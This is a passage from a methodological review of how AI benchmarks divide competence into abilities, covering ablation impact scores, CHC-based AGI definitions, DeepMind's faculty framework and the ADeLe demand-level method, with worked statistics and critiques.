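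For each ability, the team calculated which of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) had the most influence on its answers to those questions. They set the top 1.024% of the weights in its feed-forward layers to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

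If a model falls from 65% to 61% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, the impact is 4 / 40 = 0.10.

On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, damaging Llama-3.1-8B's factual recall hurt its performance more (an impact of 0.091) than damaging its quantitative reasoning (0.060). On LogiQA, a logic test, damaging common sense and damaging reasoning about time each had an impact of 0.033, while damaging deduction had an impact of only 0.019. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different mixtures of them.

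The experiment lacks two important controls. Kim and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove the same number of random weights. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, all ten kinds of damage had an impact between 0.09 and 0.13. They take this to mean that programming needs every ability, but perhaps any damage of this size makes a model worse at writing code that runs. They also don't show that each kind of damage mostly affects its own ability, for example that damaging deduction harms deduction questions more than the other nine sets of questions. Without that evidence, it is unclear what each kind of damage removed.

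Kim and colleagues' numbers need caution. Their accuracies for one benchmark, NQ-Open, imply that damaging recall from a passage has an impact of 0.33, but their full list of impact scores gives 0.09. Some kinds of damage improved LogiQA results, which they take as evidence that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance, but the listed scores imply gains of less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Profiles for the three models they tested had an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by their formula even two sets of ten random numbers would usually score above 0.5.

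### Concepts with parts and abilities that improve together

Two tests with the same label can correlate weakly without either being a bad test. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs that need not correlate, and a weak correlation is no reason to drop one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that it makes little sense to validate safety benchmarks against each other, because they cover different kinds of harm rather than a single competence. A model might refuse to help with weapons and still reveal private email addresses, and a developer needs to know about both.

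This defence works well for a broad label like "safety", but less well for narrower ones. If bias has separate parts for race and gender, two tests of gender bias should still agree with each other. Anyone who divided gender bias further, for example into stereotyped answers about strangers and unequal income predictions, would have to show that each part exists by measuring it in at least two ways. Otherwise, any disagreement between tests could count as the discovery of a new part.

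The opposite problem is that strong correlations may hide distinct abilities that developers improve together, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the general factor that runs through most benchmarks, and suggest that future studies do so. Removing it may not be enough to separate reasoning from knowledge. If all the tests depend equally on the general factor, two correlations that are equal before its removal will also be equal afterwards, and the correlations they found were almost equal. Separate abilities can still be visible when there is a strong general factor, as in the earlier example, where mathematics and reading tests correlated more strongly within a subject than between subjects. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct in these 53 models, either they rise and fall together almost perfectly or each test draws on both.

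Larger samples and more detailed statistical models can reveal differences that average correlations miss. Hardy and colleagues estimated how scores change with AI model size after separating the general factor from each benchmark's own factor. They found that as models grow, performance can improve on one benchmark and worsen on another, and that the same further training can have opposite effects on two benchmarks.

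Researchers could test the distinction between reasoning and knowledge more directly by giving the same models a search engine and running both kinds of test again. Scores on factual questions should rise a lot, while scores on logic puzzles that contain all the necessary information should barely change. If scores on a "reasoning" benchmark rose as much as scores on the factual questions, missing knowledge was probably holding the benchmark scores down.

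## Dividing competence by a theory of human cognition

Benchmark developers often have no strong reason for calling a test "reasoning" rather than something else. Some researchers have therefore taken their list of abilities from the study of human cognition, which draws on a century of test data, and looked for tests of each ability. They aim to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with the breadth of human intelligence.

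### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll taxonomy

The best-known list is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) taxonomy, which combines two earlier schemes. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell split general intelligence into fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills they have acquired. John Horn later added abilities such as visual processing and speed. In a 1993 book, John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of human test scores and found similar abilities, arranged in three layers. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes the layers as dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and a general factor, g, at the top.

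Analysts find the layers by repeating factor analysis. They infer the narrow skills from correlations between tests, the broad abilities from correlations between narrow skills, and g from correlations between broad abilities. A simplified example leaves out the narrow skills. If puzzle tests load at 0.8 on fluid reasoning, which loads at 0.9 on g, then two puzzle tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If a symbol-matching test loads at 0.8 on processing speed, which loads at 0.6 on g, then it correlates with a puzzle test at only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.35. Gaps like this are the evidence for separate broad abilities.

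The taxonomy has strong support as a description of human abilities, and most major intelligence tests now follow it, but parts of it remain disputed. Horn, for instance, rejected the general factor that Carroll put at the top.

### A ten-part definition of AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as well developed as those of an educated adult. They adapted the CHC taxonomy into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system with 100 points counts as AGI. The table gives one example task for each ability and the points they gave two OpenAI models.

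| Ability | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
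| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story that the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These profiles are badly out of date. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, and the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models in August 2026. The scores don't show how current models such as GPT-6 Astra perform, but they still illustrate how the method works.

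The zeros have different causes. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't take in images or sound, so its zeros for vision and hearing reflect missing inputs rather than poor processing. Its zero for reasoning came from failing the tasks. Both models scored zero for memory storage because they had to learn the context afresh in every conversation.

The framework specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions or automatic scoring. People grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different totals. This makes the definition harder to game or outgrow, but less reliable. The marks are also coarse. Both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), so the profile can't show whether GPT-5 had improved. Test conditions also matter, since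 GPT-5 answered in its "Auto" mode, and its slower "thinking" mode might have scored higher on reasoning but lower on speed.

Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish real abilities from "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a developer can make up for missing long-term memory by putting a whole project's history into the prompt. They object that this takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task requires weeks of context.

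### Weights and averages

An average lets strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage averages 90, the same as a system that scores 90 on all ten, but its minimum is 0. Hendrycks and colleagues, who give almost the same example, say such a system would have a form of amnesia and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

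Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with such a gap isn't generally intelligent, whatever its average. Fourati replaces the average with a family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the ability scores, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores), and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) for p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%.

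A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, one millionth of a full score. This choice has a large effect on the result:

| Rule | Nine at 100, one at 0 | All ten at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 | 90 |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 1 | 63 | 90 |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 0.0001 | 25 | 90 |
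| Geometric mean, zero kept | 0 | 90 |
| Minimum | 0 | 90 |

No realistic test could distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%, yet the geometric mean is 63 in the first case and 25 in the second. Replacing GPT-5's zero with 1% would raise its score on Fourati's full measure from 24% to about 36%. Fourati defends the 24% by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because percentages from different tests are not on a common scale, and the puzzles cover only part of the ten abilities.

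Reynolds accepts the average but objects to equal weights, because a system that can't retain anything can't build on experience, whereas a slow one can still learn. Reynolds suggests weights based partly on how strongly each ability loads on g in people, such as 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed. However, applying these weights to the published profiles raises GPT-5's total from 57 to 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to 30. The system with perfect scores on everything except storage rises from 90 to 93.

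Reynolds's argument supports doing the opposite. A loading on g describes how an ability varies with others among people, nearly all of whom can form new memories, so it can't show what happens to a mind that can't form any. Reynolds presents the weights only as a starting point, acknowledges that they rely on correlations, and proposes revising them once researchers have weakened one ability at a time in AI systems and measured the effect on the others.

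Reynolds also criticises testing a system only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score measured something temporary. One of Reynolds's remedies is to repeat the tests under changed conditions and correlate the new profile with the old one. But this correlation would be perfect even if every score halved, so testers would also need to publish the scores.

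### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's framework avoids the aggregation problem by not calculating a total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

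The DeepMind researchers propose testing a system in three stages:

1. Run the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions, several formats and an independent auditor.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of these people that the system outperforms.

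The researchers say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is about the usual figure for human tests.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind choose to test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that outsiders often can't separate a model from the software around it, and that results for the model alone wouldn't represent the product people use. But they acknowledge that a system that looks up historical events on the internet shows that it can search, not that it remembers them. They say the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

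### Early results from the competition

The profiles in the DeepMind paper are of hypothetical systems. To get real tests, DeepMind launched a competition with a $200,000 prize fund on the data-science site Kaggle. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and asked for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing evaluations: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

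*Optimizer Benchmark*, an entry on executive functions, had models plan staff schedules of increasing size and compared each one with the best possible schedule. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the average score fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 85.4 to 53.6 on medium schedules but lost by 31.2 to 47.6 on large ones, so a single planning score would depend heavily on the mix of sizes. In *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, seven models scored between 0.30 and 0.58 on the entry's own scale. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in both tests.

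*Turn Bench*, a set of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through, won a prize in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its developers, describes how a Claude Haiku model spent five in-game days building a farm that could no longer be finished in time. The model's output described this as a critical mistake, but it kept building. Five human testers found the games trivial, but five people fall far short of the representative sample the framework requires.

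The developer attributes another model's failure to both poor working memory and inflexibility, so the games don't isolate one ability. The developer also doubts that language models have cognitive abilities in the human sense, and concedes that nothing yet links *Turn Bench* scores to performance in practical use.

The competition's judging also drew complaints. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that online commenters alleged that one winning entry was AI-generated. It also reports that a different winner, *GAUGE*, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty, received a grand prize.

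### Where the two lists differ

Both lists have ten entries and both draw on research into human cognition, but they would expose different weaknesses.

| Feature | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | One of the ten abilities | Measured across tasks, but not a faculty |
| Metacognition | No separate score; avoiding hallucinations earns 4 points | A basic faculty |
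| Planning and adapting | 2 points, within reasoning | Mostly in executive functions, a basic faculty |
| Mathematics | One of the ten abilities | No separate faculty |
| Tools that fill a gap | May hide a weakness | Part of the system if built in |

Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that could neither plan nor adapt when the rules changed would directly lose only 2 of 100 points. On DeepMind's profile, it would be near the bottom of one of the ten scales. A slow but otherwise excellent system could lose 10 points under the Hendrycks scheme without showing a weakness in any of DeepMind's faculties. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of the faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it.

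Even GPT-5's zero depends on how the list divides memory. Reynolds notes that the CHC taxonomy treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. If they had kept it whole and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have scored 20% for long-term memory and had no zeros. Its average over the resulting nine abilities would be 61%, not very different from the original 57%. But its geometric mean would be 54%, whereas the original profile's is zero unless one replaces the zero score. The split makes good practical sense, because knowing many facts from training is very different from remembering yesterday's conversation. But this reason comes from how AI systems work, not from human test data.

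### Whether human categories fit machines

The argument for using human categories is that people are the only undisputed case of general intelligence. If psychologists know which abilities make up human intelligence, a machine that matches people on all of them should be generally intelligent too. This argument assumes that psychologists' list of abilities is complete, that abilities divide in machines as they do in people, and that the same test measures the same ability in both.

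Neither group claims that its list is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and use tests specific to English. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their categories, and point out that some systems can already sense their surroundings with laser ranging, which people can't. Since both groups want to compare AI with people, they need to cover only human abilities. Even that is difficult for a list built on factor analysis, which misses any ability that all healthy adults share equally. Burnell and colleagues also drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can reveal such abilities.

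Data from AI models give little support to the assumption that their abilities divide in the same way as people's. Ilić and Gignac couldn't fit the four human abilities they started from, and the psychological groupings that Hou and colleagues tested barely improved predictions. There is also reason to expect a difference. People learn mathematics by storing new memories over many years, so someone who had never been able to store any would know very little. GPT-5 learned its mathematics in training and scored full marks in it, despite scoring zero for memory storage.

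This difference also weakens Fourati's case for penalising uneven profiles. Fourati cites evidence that human abilities depend on each other, so that poor working memory, for instance, limits reasoning. Researchers would have to test whether a gap limits an AI system in the same way. A plain profile requires fewer assumptions. Each score can be informative even if the ten abilities aren't separate factors in machines, just as a check-up can list blood pressure and weight separately although they are related.

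The remaining assumption, that a test measures the same ability in people and machines, is what psychometricians call measurement invariance. It requires that a person and a model with the same level of an ability have the same chance of success on each item:

P(success | θ, person) = P(success | θ, model)

Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0 for people, but difficulties of −3 and 2 for models. With a discrimination of 1, a person of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of answering each correctly, while a model at the same level has a 95% chance on the first and a 12% chance on the second. Testers could make the model look better or worse than the average person by choosing more items of one kind.

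*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standardised human tests make the procedure repeatable but don't by themselves establish construct validity or invariance for AI. It also distinguishes the evidence for the CHC taxonomy from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests. A century of human data supports the taxonomy, but it doesn't support giving each ability 10 points.

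Some of the tasks probably measure different things in people and models. Repeating a short list of digits strains a person's working memory, but a language model can copy the list from its prompt. To say which letter is missing from a word, a person has to recognise letters, but a model receives text as tokens that may each contain several letters. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves attribute GPT-4's failure on letter tasks to tokenisation. People and models also differ in training. Human tests assume that the person hasn't practised on thousands of similar questions. As Krakauer recounts, François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which a system with enough training data can acquire without any general ability to reason.

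Both groups anticipated part of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions and use similar new ones, so that a system can't rely on memorised answers. Burnell and colleagues want private questions in several formats and list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty. These precautions help against memorisation and quirks of format, but a model can copy a new list of digits as easily as an old one. To check invariance directly, researchers would have to give the same items to many people and many models and compare how the items rank by difficulty for people and for models. If the rankings differed greatly, a score called "working memory" in people would need another name in models.

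## Dividing competence by what tasks demand

A test designed for people may measure something different in a language model. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by rating how much of each ability a task requires, instead of starting from human test scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026, and its supplement (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several of the method's assumptions.

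ADeLe gives every item a demand level on each of 18 scales and every AI system an ability level on the same scales. When a system fails an item, comparing the two sets of levels should show which ability fell short. The comparison should also predict how the system will do on new items.

### Rating the items

Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of everyday life and of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover other features that make an item harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, tests or web pages, so a model may have memorised the answer to an item with a low level. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. An item made up of ten easy sums,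 all of which must be right, has a higher volume than one sum but needs no more skill with numbers. A separate score, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels 0 to 5, with three example items per level. Level 5 also includes anything harder. Working out how A relates to E from a chain of statements such as "all A are B" and "no C are D" might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds.

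OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated 50 items on each scale and then worked towards a consensus. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five raters and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is the usual standard.

### Reading an ability off a curve

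Zhou and colleagues estimate an ability in three steps:

1. At each demand level, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. An item that needs level 2 attention and level 5 chemistry says little about attention.
2. Calculate the system's success rate at each level.
3. Fit a logistic curve to these rates and find the level at which success is 50%.

The curve is the item response curve with an item's demand level in place of its difficulty, where θ is the system's ability and a is the steepness of the curve. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 62% of 3,785 natural science items right, and its ability based on those items is 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 item would lower its average to below 40%, but wouldn't change its success rate at each level or its ability.

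Suppose a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a test item demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities but is two levels short on the second. Zhou and colleagues predict that it will fail and attribute the failure to the second ability. The prediction would change if a developer raised that ability above 4 or someone rewrote the item to demand less of it.

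Unlike factor analysis, this procedure uses the results of only one system. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, argues that factors are unstable because the population of models keeps changing. Factor analysis also misses an ability that all current models share, but ADeLe can measure it. But the team chose the 18 scales in advance, so the curves can't show whether the scales correspond to separate abilities. In the ratings, the scale for forming concepts and abstractions correlates at more than 0.8 with two others.

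### Profiles of benchmarks and models

The ratings show what a benchmark requires before any model has taken it. Zhou and colleagues look for a wide range of levels on the abilities the benchmark is supposed to measure and low levels on the rest. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of levels to reveal much difference between models.

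The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they actually measured. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the largest overlap, at 40% of the abilities on either list. Nine of the 14 had no overlap. The standard for measuring an ability is strict, since a benchmark with all its logic items at level 3 would fail it but could still show whether a model reaches level 3.

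The 15 models ranged from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which got 10% of the whole battery right, to o1, which got 84%. Larger models were much stronger on knowledge, and small models trained on a larger model's output were weaker. Models that reason in writing before they answer were stronger at mathematics and logic. They were also stronger at picking out relevant information and at modelling other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters. In both families where sizes were known, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale.

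These comparisons are not controlled experiments. OpenAI's o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its written reasoning, and the small reasoning models come from a different family from the Llama models. The result for other minds is based on only about 300 items. A cleaner test would be to run one model on the same items with and without written reasoning.

### Predicting individual answers

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each AI model to predict whether the model would answer a given item correctly. Each predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its only inputs were the item's 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared this method with a similar predictor that used word embeddings (numerical summaries of the question's words) and with a language model they fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

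The table shows the chance that a predictor rates an item the model got right above one it got wrong, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures for the embeddings and the fine-tuned model come from the preprint, and the rest come from the *Nature* supplement.

| Input to the predictor | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
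|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Question text (fine-tuned model) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Six of the 19 ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, but training on them took 4 seconds on a laptop processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics chip. The 4 seconds excludes the computationally heavy step of having GPT-4o rate the items. On new benchmarks, the ratings did clearly better, while the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. In the preprint, the probabilities predicted from the ratings differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average for familiar tasks and four for new benchmarks, compared with four and twelve for the fine-tuned model.

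The last row matters most for deciding whether to divide competence. It uses a single rating, which Zhou and colleagues got by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was on a scale from 1 to 5. All 19 ratings together outperformed this single rating by 0.109 on familiar tasks but by only 0.048 on new benchmarks. For two of the four small DeepSeek models, the single rating predicted results on new benchmarks slightly better than all 19 did. Rating demands separately therefore adds information, but over half of its advantage disappears on unfamiliar material, where a prediction would be most useful.

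Six ratings did nearly as well as 19. They were logical reasoning, abstraction, knowledge of formal sciences, finding relevant information, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, and unguessability. But Zhou and colleagues selected these six because they mattered most in the same data, and the ranking varied between model families. Knowledge of natural science ranked fourth for the DeepSeek models and outside the top ten for the other two families. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise against dropping scales based on one set of benchmarks.

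Some of the accuracy comes from ratings that don't measure ability. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks, although it had no information about an item's subject or the reasoning it required. A predictor that used only the other 16 ratings scored 0.827 and 0.731, so the scales for abilities and knowledge are useful by themselves.

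The choice of scales matters too. A predictor based on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels from recall to evaluation, scored only 0.659 on familiar tasks, worse than the single difficulty rating. The ADeLe Team plays down this choice, saying the initial list is not very important as long as researchers test its predictions.

### Reasoning up to a level

People who disagree about whether AI can reason often compare scores from benchmarks that demand very different amounts of reasoning. A small DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solves nearly all the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. On the olympiad problems in OlymMATH, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Someone could use these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't.

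The scores are compatible because the tests demand different levels of reasoning. GSM8K is at the low end of the reasoning scales, the easy olympiad problems are mostly around level 3, and the hard ones are mostly at level 4. A model whose ability lies between 3 and 4 should do much worse on the hard half. With a curve steepness of 2, a model with an ability of 3.5 would score 73% at level 3 and 27% at level 4. A model with an ability of 6 would fall only from 99.8% to 98%, and a model with an ability of 1 would fail nearly everything on both halves. The size of the drop therefore depends on where a model is on the scale, and a large drop doesn't show that the model's reasoning is fake. The ADeLe Team concludes that AI can reason "but only up to a point", and the method can locate that point for each model.

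Demand levels can also show what makes one benchmark harder than another. GPQA Diamond is the harder subset of a collection of graduate-level science questions, and developers often report it as a reasoning test. It demands more knowledge than the full collection but slightly less reasoning, so a higher score on it is better evidence that a model knows more science than that it reasons better.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking*, which found that models' scores on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to volume, because the puzzles' volume rose while their reasoning demands stayed between about levels 2 and 4. This is a good reason not to read the collapse as a limit on how difficult a single reasoning step the models can handle. It doesn't explain why the models began to write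 less working as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed. Keeping a long chain of steps free of mistakes may also be part of what people mean by reasoning, in which case the disagreement becomes one about how to define reasoning.

These explanations also came after the results. A direct test would give models items with high reasoning demands and low demands on everything else, and check whether success falls at the predicted level. Zhou and colleagues found only a few such items in their battery and say such items are hard to write.

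### Levels on different scales

A level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. In the original design, each step up makes success about ten times rarer among the world's population:

p = √10 × 10^(−L)

Here p is the share of people who would succeed at level L, which is about 32% at level 1 and about one person in 3,000 at level 4. One of the preprint's examples fits this scale badly. The preprint suggests level 4 for a well-known test in which a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Most children pass this test by about the age of five.

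*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) checked the steps against human results from five sources, including international school tests and ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles. A language model rated the items with the ADeLe rubrics. Other models estimated how many people worldwide would succeed on each item, given the success rate in the original sample and a description of who was in it. Romero and colleagues then calculated how much rarer success became with each level.

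| Scales | Fall in success per level | Fall over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 times | about 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 times | about 290 times |
| Intended for every scale | 10 times | 100 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 times | 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 times | 26 times |
| Comprehension and expression; spatial reasoning | about 1 (no fall) | about 1 |

Romero and colleagues consider the knowledge and metacognition scales well calibrated, but even on these scales a gain of two levels means much less than it should. On the scale for modelling other minds, people did better on items with higher levels, probably because there were too few hard items for a reliable estimate.

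The corrected figures are uncertain because nobody tested a sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues checked the language models' estimates by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for using the subgroup's rate unadjusted. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83, so by this measure the language models made the estimates worse. The gap between 32 and 1 is wide enough to be fairly strong evidence that the scales differ, but the exact numbers could easily change.

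Because the scales have different step sizes, comparing a system's scores on different scales is misleading. A system with an ability of 5 in knowledge and 4 in attention isn't necessarily better at knowledge, relative to people. Comparing two systems on the same scale is still reasonable. The different step sizes also don't affect the item-level predictions, because a decision tree uses only the order of the levels on each scale. The ability estimates are less reliable, because they leave out items on which another demand is "higher", which assumes that levels on different scales are comparable.

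### Mixed demands and compensation

The rule for selecting items allows ties, so an item that demands level 4 knowledge and level 4 reasoning counts towards both abilities. Weak reasoning can therefore lower a system's knowledge score. Suppose a system gets 80% of level 4 knowledge items right when they need little reasoning and 40% when they also need level 4 reasoning. If the battery has equal numbers of both kinds, the system's success rate at level 4 is 60%, and its estimated knowledge ability is probably above 4. If nine tenths of the items need both, the rate is 44% and the estimate is probably below 4. Changing the mix of items within a level can thus change the estimate, although adding copies of every item at that level can't, as the Llama example showed.

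The prediction of failure for the system with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. That isn't always true. People can recognise a friend by face or by voice, so someone with poor eyesight may still succeed. Zhou and colleagues explored this by turning each gap between ability and demand into a chance of success, with a standard logistic curve, and combining the chances with different kinds of average. In the example, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%:

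| Way of combining | Chance of success in the example | Prediction score over 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value (no compensation) | 12% | not reported |
| Geometric mean | 52% | 0.738 |
| Between the two means (exponent 0.25) | 57% | 0.757 |
| Ordinary average | 67% | 0.741 |

The rule that predicted best gives the system a better than even chance on the item it is supposed to fail. This isn't strong evidence that abilities compensate for each other, because the three scores are close and any average gives credit for ability beyond what the item needs. But the results don't establish that abilities don't compensate, either. The random forest avoids the problem because it can learn from the data which shortages of ability cause failure, and it predicts much better than any of these formulas.

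Some tasks depend on a tendency, such as willingness to take risks, as well as on ability, and a stronger tendency isn't always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends the rating method to such tasks by giving each item a lower and an upper limit for the tendency. One item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless system would choose the $500 gamble and an overcautious one the certain $10. Ratings of tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

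### The 50% mark and the annotating model

An ability of 4 means even odds at level 4, which is too unreliable for most practical uses. As with time horizons, how much lower the level for 80% success is depends on the steepness of the curve:

80% level = θ − 1.386 / a

If two abilities both score 4.3, one with a steepness of 3 reaches 80% success at level 3.8, while one with a steepness of 0.5 reaches it only when demand falls to level 1.5. These differences matter in ADeLe because the curves for attention are steep and those for social science knowledge are much flatter. Zhou and colleagues report the area under the curve rather than the 50% level. The two are nearly equal for strong systems, but the area can be much higher for weak ones. For example, with a steepness of 0.5 and a 50% level of 1, the area is 1.9.

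The ratings don't depend much on using GPT-4o as the rater. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the items instead, the prediction score on familiar tasks was 0.835, almost the same as with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models, so its predictability doesn't come from rating its own test. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed less with people and gave a score of 0.803. Reordering the answer options on 200 questions barely changed GPT-4o's ratings.

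However, GPT-4o's ratings show signs of bias on individual scales. Zhou and colleagues found several cases in which it rated an item two or more levels above the human consensus, and none in which it rated one that far below. For example, it rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied science knowledge, while people rated it 0. Ratings that are too high make a system look more capable, because its successes on easy items count as successes at a high level.

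Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o failed more often on items where its rating differed from the human one. The average correlation across the 18 scales was only −0.06, which they take as reassuring. With 50 items per scale, about one correlation in 20 should fall outside ±0.28 by chance, but five of the 18 did. Some of those five were positive and others negative, so they offset each other in the average.

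### From o1 to current models

The profiles describe models released between 2023 and early 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful ones have appeared since. The rubrics can still rate new items, but the old ability levels don't apply to a new model, which must be tested on the battery. A reduced version with 6,179 items gave nearly the same profiles at lower cost.

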